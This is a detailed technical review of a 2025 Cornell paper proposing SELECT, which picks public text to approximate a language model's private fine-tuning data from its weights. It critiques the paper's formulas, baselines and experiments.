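# Jack Morris and colleagues on approximating a language model's training data from its weights

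## The problem: public weights, undisclosed training data

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) is a paper by John X. Morris, Junjie Oscar Yin, Woojeong Kim, Vitaly Shmatikov and Alexander Rush, all of Cornell University. It deals with language models that a company lets anyone download without releasing the training text. Morris and his colleagues ask how much an outsider can work out about that text from the model alone. They propose a method called SELECT, which searches public text for passages that would train a similar model.

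John X. (Jack) Morris finished a doctorate in 2025 at Cornell, where Morris worked with Rush and Shmatikov. Morris then cofounded Engram, a company whose language models acquire lasting knowledge about the organizations that use them, according to AI Engineer's *Jack Morris*, a conference speaker profile. The paper appeared as a preprint in June 2025. Morris said that August that first work on the question would go to COLM, a language modeling conference, and the preprint mentions a planned "camera-ready version", the final copy that authors send to a conference. But dblp's *John X. Morris*, a page in a computer science bibliography, still listed only the preprint on November 4, 2025, so publication at COLM is unconfirmed.

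### What training does to the weights

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The adjustable numbers in the formula are called weights, or parameters. To train the model, developers run it on a piece of text and compute the loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next (or, in a classifier, to the correct label). They then compute the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would change as each weight increases, and use it to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

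The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The simplest one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), averages the gradients from a small batch of examples, multiplies the average by a small constant called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. Adam, which Morris and colleagues used to train their own test models, also adjusts the size of each weight's step according to that weight's past gradients.

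Training usually happens in two stages. Pretraining on an enormous body of general text produces a base model, with weights θ0. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller dataset, chosen to make the model follow instructions, say, or sort news stories by topic, and it produces the final model, with weights θf. Under plain SGD the steps of fine-tuning just add up, as Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks*, write out for image classifiers:

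θf − θ0 = −(learning rate) × (sum, over all steps, of the average gradient of that step's batch)

The left side of the equation is the weight difference, which anyone who can download both models can compute. Every term on the right comes from particular training examples, which is the basic reason to expect the weights to carry information about the data. But an outsider sees only the total, and each gradient in it depends on the weights at that step of training. Nobody published those intermediate weights.

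### Who publishes both models, and what an attacker gets

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but its training data is usually not public. A year after the Cornell paper, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, still described the training recipes of released models as "rarely disclosed".

Morris and colleagues give two examples. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on top of an earlier base model and released the weights of both, and people have speculated publicly a good deal about what data it used to turn the base model into R1. Meta released the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, but not the instruction data. Llama 3 fits the problem better because DeepSeek trained R1 partly by reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores given to its own outputs, so no single fixed dataset accounts for the whole difference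 between R1's weights and the base model's.

Morris and colleagues treat the outsider as an attacker who has θ0 and θf, a program that runs the model, and as much public text as they want to download. They also assume the attacker knows the name of the optimizer and the number of training steps, which is a little generous because a company can easily leave both out of its release notes.

The attacker has no examples of the true fine-tuning data, no weights saved partway through fine-tuning, and no validation data, meaning held-out examples of the task that could be used to check a guess. The lack of validation data matters because a standard way of picking useful training data is to compare each candidate's gradient with the gradient of some validation examples. Morris and colleagues do use a validation set, which the attacker would not have, but only for scoring. After SELECT has chosen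 its texts, they retrain a model on them for 100 passes and keep the version that does best on the validation data.

### Is there room in the weights?

The paper opens by comparing the sizes of models and their training data. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about 2 TB of disk. The dataset used to fine-tune it may hold thousands to millions of examples and take up less than 1 GB. The authors therefore write that a model may be too small to memorize all its pretraining text but can "easily memorize" a fine-tuning set.

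File size is a crude measure, since most of the bits in a weight do not store training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the previous month with mostly different coauthors, gives a better one. The team trained small models of the GPT-2 design from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens, each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict one only by having stored it. Each contains exactly 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits of information. A model that assigns a sequence a high probability can be used to compress it, and if the compressed version takes 100 bits, the model must hold the other 604. The team added up the bits held across the whole dataset, then kept enlarging the dataset until the total stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Averaged over model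 shapes, the limit was 3.51 for weights in 16-bit precision and 3.83 in 32-bit, so doubling the bits in each weight added very little storage.

The SELECT experiments use GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model, for classification. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 1.28 billion bits, or about 160 MB. The fine-tuning sets in those experiments have 10,000 texts of at most 64 tokens. At around four characters per token, that is roughly 2.5 MB of plain text, and less once compressed. The model's estimated capacity is therefore more than sixty times the size of the data.

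GPT-2 medium has about 2,000 bits of capacity per token of its fine-tuning set, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has about 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion pretraining tokens. This is why the paper tries to approximate fine-tuning data rather than pretraining data.

It is unclear how far to trust the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, because it varies with the experimental set-up. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Allen-Zhu and Li, put the capacity for factual knowledge at about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 from a test with random labels, modelled on that of Morris and colleagues. The difference hardly matters for the worked example, because GPT-2 medium would hold about 35 MB even at 0.78 bits per parameter.

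The more serious worry is that these numbers describe what a model can hold after very long training. The random-sequence models trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences, so even in a dataset of 4 million sequences, each one came up about 500 times. The GPT-2 medium models in the SELECT experiments went through their fine-tuning data only three times, and they started from weights that already stored what they had learned in pretraining. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) is closer to that situation because it measures adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of an existing model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adapter stored 2.00 bits per parameter. On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, with the largest dataset, the measured amount was zero. That adapter had learned the general statistics of random tokens, but training had not brought any sequence below the 704 bits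 at which the measure starts to count. These results are lower bounds, because the training was short and the measure excludes partly learned sequences. Still, they are a good reason not to estimate how much a fine-tuned model has memorized of its fine-tuning set by multiplying its parameter count by 3.6 bits.

Even when a model has stored information about a text, researchers may not be able to recover the text from it. They measure how many bits the model holds about a text by computing the probability the model gives it, which requires already having the text. Morris and his coauthors on the memorization paper trained models on real web text and tried two attacks. In membership inference, they tried to tell whether a given text was in the training data. In extraction, they gave the model the start of a training text and checked whether it produced the rest exactly. In some cases membership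 inference reached a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, while the extraction rate was zero. The models had retained something about those texts that this kind of prompting could not bring out.

### The ideal search

Suppose computing power were no object. The natural thing to look for would be a dataset which, used to fine-tune the base model, lands on the final model:

D* = the dataset D that minimizes ‖θf − T(θ0, D)‖

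T is the training procedure, which takes starting weights and a dataset and returns trained weights. The bars denote the distance between two sets of weights. An attacker who knows the optimizer and the number of steps can run T.

The first obstacle is that scoring a candidate dataset takes a complete training run, and there are too many candidates to try them all. Even in a small version of the problem, there are more than 10^1,400 ways to choose 1,000 texts from a pool of 10,000. With images, researchers avoid this search by starting from one bad guess and improving it. They run the training, measure how far the resulting weights are from the target, and use gradients to work out how to change each pixel to bring them closer. This takes a lot of compute, but it works at small scale.

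The second obstacle is that text can't be adjusted in small steps, the way an image can by making a pixel one percent brighter. A language model receives each token as an entry number in a table, looks up the list of numbers stored there, and computes with those. Gradients can flow back to the looked-up numbers but not to the entry number, which changes only in whole steps.

### What worked on images

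Training images have been recovered from image classifiers, which don't face that second obstacle. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Haim, Vardi and colleagues trained small networks on 500 images to tell two classes apart, such as animals and vehicles. They relied on a theorem that a certain idealized kind of training drives the weights toward a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training image that lies right at the edge of the decision. This gives a system of equations in which the images are the unknowns. One of their networks has about 4 million weights, which gives about 4 million equations for some 1.5 million unknown pixel values. Solving the system approximately produced noisy but recognizable copies of real training images, about 50 of the 500 by Tian and colleagues' count. The method needed only the final weights, not θ0, but the setup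 stayed close to the theory, with simple networks, tiny initial weights in the first layer and a million passes through the data.

Tian and colleagues moved to a more realistic case that is also closer to the language-model problem. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18, a standard deep image network, on a few dozen images and worked from both the initial and the final weights. Their method starts with images of pure noise and simulates the entire fine-tuning run on them. It then compares the simulated weight difference with the real one, adjusts the pixels to shrink the gap, and repeats. They report recovering nearly all of 50 training images and about 80 of 120, though average similarity to the originals was only 0.20 for the set of 50 and 0.12 for the set of 120, on a scale where identical images score 1. The larger job took 15 hours and 22 GB of memory on one graphics card, and they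 name memory as a main limit on going further.

Even if someone could run the ideal search, it could return a dataset that leads to nearly the right weights but contains material that was never in the training set. In a side experiment, Morris and colleagues gave the method 60 blank images to fill for a network that had seen only 40. The method matched the real weight difference well and recovered the 40, but it filled the other 20 with odd pictures that showed little trace of the real data.

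Morris and colleagues slightly overstate the difficulty when they say that backpropagating to the input, as the image methods do, is "not possible with discrete language data". In an appendix, Tian and colleagues applied their simulation to TinyBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to classify short sentences. Of the 15 reconstructions they print, five match the original word for word ("the boy ran" is one), and most of the others have largely the right words in the wrong order. But the sentences are very short and the model is very small, and nothing in the result suggests that the approach would work on 10,000 passages and a network the size of GPT-2 medium, let alone Llama 3.

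Morris and colleagues therefore chose to select text instead of generating it. SELECT searches a seed corpus of public text for a small subset whose combined gradient points along the weight difference. This avoids both a training run for every candidate and the need to change words by fractional amounts. They aim to find data "as effective for finetuning as the actual data", which is a lower goal than recovering the actual data. The selected data may not resemble the private text, and SELECT can return a private text only if the seed corpus already contains a copy of it.

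## How SELECT chooses public text

Morris and colleagues start from the guess that the first step of fine-tuning, taken from θ0, already points roughly toward θf. If so, an attacker can test any public text by computing how training on it would change the base model's weights and checking whether that change points the same way as the weight difference. In most of the experiments, SELECT picks 1,000 texts from the seed corpus.

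The check is a dot product: multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. The total is large when the lists point in similar directions, near zero when they are unrelated and negative when they are opposed. Since SGD subtracts the gradient, the score for a single text x is

score(x) = −∇ℓ(x; θ0) · (θf − θ0)

Here ∇ℓ(x; θ0) is the gradient of the loss on x at the base model's weights. The paper's printed formula lacks the minus sign, evidently by mistake, because without it the formula would pick texts that push the model away from θf. Huang, Bilkhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sample Utility for Efficient Data Selection by Mimicking Model Weights*, had already used nearly the same score, with the minus sign, to find training images that would move a model's weights toward those of a good public model.

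The guess fits plain SGD better than Adam. On Adam's first step, a weight with a tiny gradient moves about as far as one with a huge gradient. After that, an example's effect also depends on earlier batches, as Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*. Their measurements do support the guess somewhat. They estimated how far individual training examples moved Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 154 saved checkpoints, toward its final weights. For most of the first half of pretraining, at most about 1% of the sampled examples moved it away. But if nearly every example helps, a positive score is not very informative, and SELECT has to rely on differences in how much each example helps.

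### Labels from the final model

In a classification task the loss depends on the correct label, but a Wikipedia passage doesn't come with a news category. SELECT therefore runs the final model on every passage in the seed corpus and uses the most probable category as the passage's pseudo-label. A model fine-tuned on AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories, will presumably label a passage about a football club as sports. It also has to assign one of the four categories to a passage about a medieval monastery, even if none fits. Morris and colleagues expect most passages to be irrelevant to the task and rely on the later steps to discard them.

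The pseudo-labels raise accuracy considerably even when the texts are chosen at random. Training one model on another model's answers is a standard technique called distillation, and it passes on the second model's behavior even when the texts have little to do with that model's training data. On AG News, 1,000 random Wikipedia passages with pseudo-labels were enough to reach about 66% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. This gain did not come from comparing weights, and someone who could only query the final model could have collected the same labels.

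So SELECT's accuracy on a classification task overstates how much information it extracts from the weight difference. Its margin over random selection is a fairer measure, because the random baseline also uses pseudo-labels.

The paper describes pseudo-labeling only for classification. In the other experiments, Llama 3.2 models learn to predict the next token of web passages, which already contain those tokens, so distillation through labels should not occur there.

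### Checkpoints on a straight line

A text that pushes the base model in one direction might push it in another later in fine-tuning. Since the attacker has no weights from partway through, SELECT makes synthetic checkpoints by averaging the base and final models:

θ̂_j = (j/P) θ0 + (1 − j/P) θf, for j = 1, …, P

P is the number of checkpoints. With P = 4, they are the base model and three mixtures that lie 25%, 50% and 75% of the way to the final model. The printed formula has a misplaced bracket that makes the average meaningless. Huang and colleagues give the same average correctly in *WARP*, where it sometimes worked better than real checkpoints.

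The score then becomes a sum over the checkpoints:

score(x) = −Σ_j ∇ℓ(x; θ̂_j) · (θf − θ̂_j)

SELECT compares the text with only one direction, because every synthetic checkpoint lies on the straight line between the two models. The difference θf − θ̂_j is therefore (j/P)(θf − θ0), the original weight difference scaled by j/P. Apart from this scaling, only the point where SELECT computes the gradient changes between checkpoints. The factor j/P gives the base model the most influence. With P = 4, the base model's gradient is multiplied by 1, and the gradient at the checkpoint nearest the final model is multiplied by 1/4. If the real training path curved, interpolation can't recover the curve.

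### Gradients small enough to store

A full gradient requires a backward pass through the entire network for every text. Morris and colleagues avoid most of that work by computing the gradient for the last layer only. In a language model, this layer is a table, W, with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model summarizes the text so far in a list of numbers, the hidden state h. It takes the dot product of h with each row to score each token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

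Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, write out the gradient of this layer. For one predicted token it is

(p − e_y) hᵀ

where p is the list of predicted probabilities and e_y is a list with a 1 for the correct token y and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the two lists in this way gives a table the same shape as W. A single forward run of the model supplies every number in it.

Putting this gradient into the single-text score shows what SELECT responds to in a text with one label:

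score(x) = h · (ΔW_y − Σ_v p_v ΔW_v)

ΔW_v is the change fine-tuning made to the row for token v. The score is high when the changes in the last layer would raise the passage's label above the other tokens that were likely under the base model. The final model assigned that label, often because fine-tuning had raised it, so most pseudo-labeled passages probably score above zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested the last-layer shortcut on a related problem, choosing fine-tuning data with the help of some examples of the target task. They compared it with LESS, an established method that uses gradients from throughout the network. Over four models and five tasks, the average gap between the two was 1.3 points. The average gap between the shortcut and random selection was only 2.6 points, so these tests could not separate methods very sharply. The two methods ranked individual texts differently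 but still chose batches whose combined gradients partly agreed, with a cosine of 0.29 against about zero for random batches. (The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both lists, so it depends only on direction and is 1 when the directions match.) This finding is more useful for SELECT, which needs a good batch more than a correct ranking.

GPT-2 also uses the table W to look up the tokens it reads. Part of the change in W during fine-tuning came from that use, and the last-layer gradient does not include that part.

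Even one layer's gradient is too large to store for every text. The paper gives no storage figures, but they can be estimated from the output layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 1,024 × 50,257 entries, or about 51 million. At two bytes per entry, the gradients would take up about 1 TB for 10,000 texts and about 100 TB for a million.

SELECT compresses each gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection. It multiplies every gradient by the same large table of random numbers, so each of the 4,096 results is a random mixture of all 51 million entries. It has to multiply the weight difference by the same table. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 theorem, guarantees that with high probability the projection roughly preserves the dot products between these lists of numbers, and SELECT uses only those dot products. After projection, the 10,000 gradients take up about 82 MB.

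Projecting to 4,096 numbers introduces a typical error of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, in each cosine, so SELECT can't reliably rank two texts whose cosines with the weight difference are closer together than that. Morris and colleagues found that projecting to only 512 numbers still beat random selection, even though the error is almost three times as large.

### Picking texts that work together

Morris and colleagues report that taking the texts with the highest scores gives "highly redundant samples". Suppose, for example, that a model has only two weights, the first controlling how readily it answers "sports" and the second "business". Fine-tuning raised both equally, so the target direction is (1, 1). Three public texts would cause the updates a = (4, 1), b = (4, 0) and c = (0, 3). Their dot products with the target are 5, 4 and 3, so taking the top two gives a and b, which are both about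 sports.

| Pair | Summed update | Dot product with (1, 1) | Cosine with (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | (8, 1) | 9 | 0.79 |
| a and c | (4, 4) | 8 | 1.00 |
| b and c | (4, 3) | 7 | 0.99 |

A greedy method that maximizes the cosine of the running sum does better. It starts with a, which has the highest cosine of the three (0.86). Adding b to a would lower the cosine to 0.79, while adding c would raise it to 1, so the method picks c next, even though c had the lowest score. Choosing by direction makes sense because the attacker can make the total move longer by training for more steps, but more steps on sports texts won't teach the model about business.

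The problem also occurs beyond two dimensions. Deng, Li and Li (2024), in *Influential Language Data Selection via Gradient Trajectory Pursuit*, chose training examples for a language model that carries out household tasks in a simulated world. With 500 examples out of 10,000, ranking by gradient scored 38.9 and random selection 42.7. With 2,000 examples, random selection scored 80.5 and ranking only 43.2, because most of the examples ranking added resembled those it had already chosen. Their own method chooses examples jointly, looking for texts that cover the part of the target that the chosen examples don't yet cover. It scored 52.7 with 500 examples and 82.1 with 2,000.

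### A gap in the paper's argument

Morris and colleagues respond to redundancy by scoring a whole batch B at once. With the sign corrected, and leaving out the synthetic checkpoints, their objective is to find the B that maximizes

Σ_{x in B} −∇ℓ(x; θ0) · (θf − θ0)

Morris and colleagues write that finding the best subset exactly would mean trying every possible one. They also call the objective submodular, which means that a text adds no more to a large batch than to a small one. For such objectives, a 1978 theorem guarantees that repeatedly picking the best next text achieves at least 63% of the best possible value, as long as adding a text never lowers the value.

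But the printed objective is a plain sum of the single-text scores, so each text adds the same amount whatever else is in the batch. This is still submodular, but only as the borderline case where returns never diminish. The best batch of 1,000 is the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, and finding it requires no search over subsets. In the example, the formula gives 9 for a and b and 8 for a and c, so it selects the redundant pair.

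As printed, the SELECT algorithm would return the same text 1,000 times. After each pick, it adds the chosen text's gradient to every candidate's gradient, then again takes the candidate with the highest dot product. The addition raises every dot product by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change, and no line removes the chosen text from the pool.

Replacing the dot product with a cosine would not fully repair the loop as printed. By the second pick, the chosen candidate's entry already includes the first text's gradient, so adding that entry to every candidate counts the first text again. The first text's weight doubles with each later pick, and after ten picks it would be 512 times the tenth text's weight. The algorithm also sets up a variable that looks like a running total for the batch but never uses it, which suggests that Morris and colleagues simplified the listing from code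 that works differently.

Under the printed formulas, SELECT and plain ranking would choose the same texts, but they got very different scores in the experiments, so the code almost certainly works differently. The formulas most likely omit a normalization, such as dividing by the length of the running sum, which would make the greedy step the cosine method of the worked example. Morris and colleagues write that all their code is on GitHub, but searches have not found the repository, so the exact form of the step is unconfirmed.

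If the step does use the cosine, the 1978 guarantee doesn't cover it. Adding b to a lowers the cosine, which breaks one condition. Returns can also grow, since adding c raises the cosine by 0.14 when added to a alone but by 0.16 when added to a and b.

Other objectives would support the argument better. According to the survey *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), an earlier method called CRAIG, which looks for a subset whose weighted gradients match those of a full dataset, does lead to a submodular objective that a greedy algorithm can handle. Nishida and colleagues use a measure that would fit SELECT's problem more directly. If a batch changes the weights by Δ, the squared distance to the final model shrinks by

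2Δ · (θf − θ0) − ‖Δ‖²

The first term is twice SELECT's dot product. The second grows quickly when the updates in a batch resemble each other, so a near-copy of a chosen text adds little or even lowers the score. If the final model in the example lies at (4, 4) and the base model at (0, 0), a and b together score 7, while a and c score 32. This measure does have diminishing returns, as long as no two texts push in opposing directions. But the attacker has to decide how large a step each text causes, which the cosine doesn't require. As the paper stands, SELECT's greedy step has experimental support but no theorem behind it.

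## What the experiments found

Morris and colleagues tested SELECT on text classifiers and on models that predict the next token. For the classifiers, they fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on AG News, DBPedia (short factual articles in 14 categories) and IMDB (positive and negative film reviews). Their description of the set-up lists newsgroup posts instead of IMDB, but the results are for IMDB. For next-token prediction, they fine-tuned the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on general web text.

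The team trained each final model on 10,000 texts of at most 64 tokens, or about 50 words. SELECT then picked 1,000 texts from a seed corpus of 10,000, usually Wikipedia passages, and the team retrained the base model on them. They ran each experiment three times, each with a new final model and seed corpus, and averaged the results.

Morris and colleagues compared SELECT with several simpler ways of choosing the 1,000 texts. The simplest is to pick at random. Top-k takes the texts with the highest individual gradient scores, and balanced top-k does the same but takes equally many from each category. P-Min takes the texts with the lowest perplexity, those a language model predicts best, and P-Max takes those with the highest. In the classification tests, every method used the final model's pseudo-labels. They used the expert, a model trained on the true fine-tuning data, to show how much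 improvement was possible.

| Test | Random | P-Min | SELECT | Expert | Share of gap closed by SELECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (accuracy, %) | 65.6 | 63.0 | 80.1 | 88.3 | 64% |
| DBPedia (accuracy, %) | 40.2 | 53.0 | 59.9 | 88.0 | 41% |
| IMDB (accuracy, %) | 55.2 | 54.4 | 63.8 | 80.9 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (perplexity, lower is better) | 3.31 | 2.76 | 2.30 | 2.01 | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (perplexity, lower is better) | 4.15 | 2.63 | 2.61 | 2.15 | 77% |

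The gap in the last column is the difference between the random score and the expert's. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity grows exponentially with loss, so the share of the gap closed for Llama depends slightly on which of the two is used. Measured in loss, SELECT closed 73% of the gap on the 3B model and 71% on the 1B model.

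SELECT has the best score in every row, but the results on IMDB are weak. SELECT's model got 63.8% of the reviews right, compared with 50% for guessing. Its average loss, 0.71, was slightly worse than the 0.69 that a model would get by calling every review equally likely to be positive or negative. Morris and colleagues suggest that SELECT does worse on DBPedia and IMDB because they have more classes and are harder to compress into 1,000 texts. That may be right for DBPedia, but IMDB has only two classes, fewer than AG News.

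Plain top-k did worse than random selection in all five tests, probably because it selects redundant examples, which SELECT's greedy step is meant to avoid. It scored 48.0% on AG News and 20.5% on DBPedia, and its perplexity on the 3B model was 9.93, three times that of random selection. Balancing the categories raised its AG News score to 61.2%, still below random selection. According to the paper's text, balanced top-k did worse than random selection on all three classification tasks, but in the paper's table it did better on IMDB, at 57.7%.

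On AG News, SELECT did about as well as random selection when only 100 texts were selected. Its advantage appeared as the selection grew toward 2,500.

### How much the gradients add

On the 1B model, P-Min almost ties with SELECT, at 2.63 against 2.61. The paper doesn't report the spread across the three runs, so the 0.02 difference could easily be due to chance. The abstract reports only the 3B model, where SELECT clearly beats P-Min.

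The near-tie matters because P-Min doesn't use gradients or the weight difference. How much it matters depends on whether the base model or the final model computed the perplexities, which the paper doesn't specify. If it was the base model, P-Min used no information from fine-tuning, and comparing the weights added almost nothing on the 1B model. If it was the final model, P-Min used information about the private data, but anyone with access to that model's probabilities through a paid service could have done the same without the weights.

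Morris and colleagues call selection by likelihood "surprisingly effective" and cite earlier work by two of them, Yin and Rush (2024). For *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush trained over 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and counted the compute spent on choosing data as well as on training. Selection by perplexity takes about one forward run of the model per text, and selection by full gradients takes about three. Neither usually improved results enough to justify the extra compute, and simpler methods, such as matching words against examples of the target task, did better for the same total compute. An attacker has no such examples, though, and compute hardly limits selection in the SELECT experiments, where retraining for 100 passes processes 100,000 texts and the seed corpus has only 10,000 to score. With a seed corpus of millions, scoring would take a much larger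 share of the compute.

P-Min's accuracy on DBPedia is uncertain because some entries in the results table look miscopied. In the vocabulary overlap column, P-Max's entries are identical to its accuracies on all three classification tasks, and P-Min's entry for IMDB also matches its accuracy. For DBPedia, P-Min's overlap is listed as 63.04 and its accuracy as 53.04. If this overlap entry was also copied from the accuracy, the real accuracy may be 63.04, which would beat SELECT's 59.91. But 63.04 is also P-Min's accuracy on AG News, so the entry may have been copied from there instead.

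The classification tests also lack a useful control, which is random selection with equal numbers from each category. The random texts came from Wikipedia, and there is no reason to expect a news classifier to spread Wikipedia passages evenly over its four topics, although Morris and colleagues write that random selection is "near-balanced for any balanced dataset". They credit SELECT with balancing the categories on its own, but an attacker could also balance random texts by pseudo-label without computing any gradients. Some of SELECT's 14-point lead on AG News may come from this balance, and the published results don't show how much.

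### Whether the chosen text resembles the private text

Morris and colleagues use two measures of how closely the approximated data resembles the real training data. Vocabulary overlap is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both datasets, divided by the number of distinct tokens in the dataset that has fewer. Optimal transport distance compares the meanings of the texts. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The distance is the smallest average amount that one dataset's embeddings would have to move to match the other's.

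On AG News, the data selected by SELECT has a distance of 1.07 from the true data, compared with 1.11 for random selection. P-Min comes slightly closer, at 1.06, but its accuracy is 17 points below SELECT's. The other classification tasks show similar changes from random selection to SELECT, with distance falling from 1.03 to 0.98 on DBPedia and from 1.16 to 1.13 on IMDB. Vocabulary overlap on AG News rises from 82.3% with random selection to 85.0% with SELECT.

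To see what a good score would look like, Morris and colleagues replaced the selected texts with true ones, a tenth at a time. The distance fell to 0.685 once all 1,000 were true. It can't reach zero because 1,000 texts have to stand in for the full 10,000. If that test used AG News, as seems likely, SELECT closed about 9% of the gap in distance between random selection and real data, but 64% of the gap in accuracy. Replacing one in ten randomly selected texts with a true one would have reduced the distance by about as much as SELECT did.

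On both Llama models, the distance barely differs between random selection (1.331) and SELECT (1.329), and vocabulary overlap is around 85% for every method. Top-k also has a distance of 1.329 on the 3B model, but its perplexity is 9.93, compared with 2.30 for SELECT. Since the two selections are equally close to the private text by the distance measure, that resemblance can't explain why SELECT's is so much better for training.

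Morris and colleagues instead suggest that the numbers were flat because the seed corpus was already very similar to the fine-tuning data. That is hard to reconcile with a distance of 1.33, which is larger than any in the classification tests, even though those tests used Wikipedia passages as the seed corpus and private data that included film reviews. However, the figures may not be comparable, because the team approximated the calculation when the exact version required too much computation.

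### Why scores can rise without resemblance

For classifiers, the pseudo-labels explain much of the result. Earlier work on model extraction, which means copying a model by collecting its outputs, shows that the texts need little resemblance to the original data. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied a model that classified film-review sentences as positive or negative. They sent it 67,349 strings of words drawn at random from a Wikipedia vocabulary and trained a second model on its outputs. The copy reached 90.1% accuracy on real reviews, against 93.1% for the original. A copy trained with Wikipedia sentences instead reached 91.4%, or 91.3% when the team kept only the most probable label for each sentence, as SELECT does.

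The result also holds for AG News. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained a news classifier to 94.5% accuracy and had it label about 112,000 Amazon product reviews. A model trained on those reviews classified news stories with 88.6% accuracy. Using other news articles, which more closely resemble the original training data, raised this by only about two points, to 90.5%.

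Both teams used far more text than SELECT's 1,000 passages, and the choice of text matters more when there is less of it. When Krishna and colleagues cut their queries to a tenth, the copy trained on Wikipedia sentences still reached 89.6%, while the one trained on random words dropped to 75.9%. In a question-answering test, they trained several versions of the original model and compared their answers. Queries on which the versions agreed were much better training data than those on which they disagreed, especially in small sets. A selection method can therefore find more useful text without checking whether it resembles the private data.

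SELECT's scores work in a similar way. Suppose the seed corpus, Wikipedia, has a passage explaining the rules of cricket, and the private data has a report of last night's match. Training on either would probably make the model more likely to answer "sports", so their gradients may point in similar directions. An embedding model would still place them some distance apart, because one is an encyclopedia entry and the other is news. SELECT can choose the most useful Wikipedia passages, but they are still encyclopedia text, which limits how far the optimal transport distance can fall.

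Pseudo-labels can't explain the Llama results, because the Llama tests don't use them. SELECT may have found text that matches the private data in ways the embeddings don't capture, such as punctuation or the way passages begin. It may also have avoided text that makes the model worse. Retraining on P-Max's hard-to-predict passages gave a perplexity of 36 on the 3B model, even though Morris and colleagues kept the best version from the 100 passes. Avoiding such passages, as P-Min does, was enough to close 76% of the gap on the 1B model. The paper doesn't report the base model's perplexity before retraining, which would help to separate these explanations. If it were close to 2.6, most of SELECT's advantage over random selection would come from doing less harm.

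### Other seed corpora and optimizers

An attacker has to choose a seed corpus without knowing what the private data looks like, so Morris and colleagues tried seven corpora for each classification task. For the AG News task, selecting from AG News itself gave 81.8% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for Wikipedia passages, 74.4% for general web passages, 69.9% for newsgroup posts and 36.3% for short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes.

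On AG News, text from the right source scored less than three points higher than Wikipedia text. Most of the remaining gap to the expert's 88.3% must have other causes, most likely that the expert trained on ten times as much text. The source mattered even less on DBPedia, where its own articles gave 60.3% and Wikipedia passages 59.4%, both far below the expert's 88.0%. That small difference is less surprising given that DBPedia draws its articles from Wikipedia. The source mattered more on IMDB, where its own reviews gave 75.6%, Rotten Tomatoes reviews 67.5% and Wikipedia passages 64.8%.

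A broad seed corpus seems to help when the right source isn't available. DBPedia's articles cover only 14 kinds of subject, and using them for AG News gave 50.5%, almost 29 points less than the general Wikipedia passages.

The size of the projection mattered less. On AG News, accuracy improved somewhat when SELECT kept more numbers from each gradient.

The last test varied the optimizer on the 1B Llama model. With Adam for the retraining, SELECT's perplexity was 1.97 when the final model had been trained with SGD, 2.15 with Adam, and 2.44 with AdamW. AdamW adds weight decay to Adam, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever the training text. Morris and colleagues think the signal is weakest after AdamW because this shrinkage becomes part of the weight difference but carries no information about the data. The strong signal after SGD is expected, since SGD fits SELECT's assumptions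 best.

The optimizer used for retraining made a smaller difference. When Adam had produced the final model, retraining with AdamW instead of Adam raised the perplexity only from 2.15 to 2.27. Even the worst combination, at 2.73, beat the best random result of 3.39, so guessing the wrong optimizer doesn't worsen an attacker's results much.

These figures are useful only for comparison with each other. In the main results for the same model, SELECT scores 2.61 and random selection 4.15, but here they score 2.15 and 3.42. The expert also scores 2.15 in the main results, so if the two sets of results were comparable, the 1.97 after SGD would mean that 1,000 substitute texts worked better than the true data. The two experiments probably differed in some way that the paper doesn't mention.

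### Limits of the design

The experiments depart most clearly from the attack the paper describes by using a validation set to pick the best version of each retrained model. All the methods got the same help, so their ranking might stay the same without it, but the absolute scores are probably too high. In the classification tests, an attacker could instead set aside some public texts and keep the version that agrees most often with the final model on them, but the paper doesn't test this.

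The paper is also unclear about which data the Llama experiment used. According to the description of the set-up, the final models were fine-tuned on web passages from MS MARCO, a search dataset, and the seed corpus was Wikipedia passages. The discussion of the results reverses these roles. Both datasets are broad collections of informative prose, so the discrepancy may not change the conclusion much, but it makes the experiment hard to repeat. The perplexities are also strangely low. They are near 2, while models of this size usually score several times higher on general web text. This could be because the calculation included the blank padding that fills out short passages.

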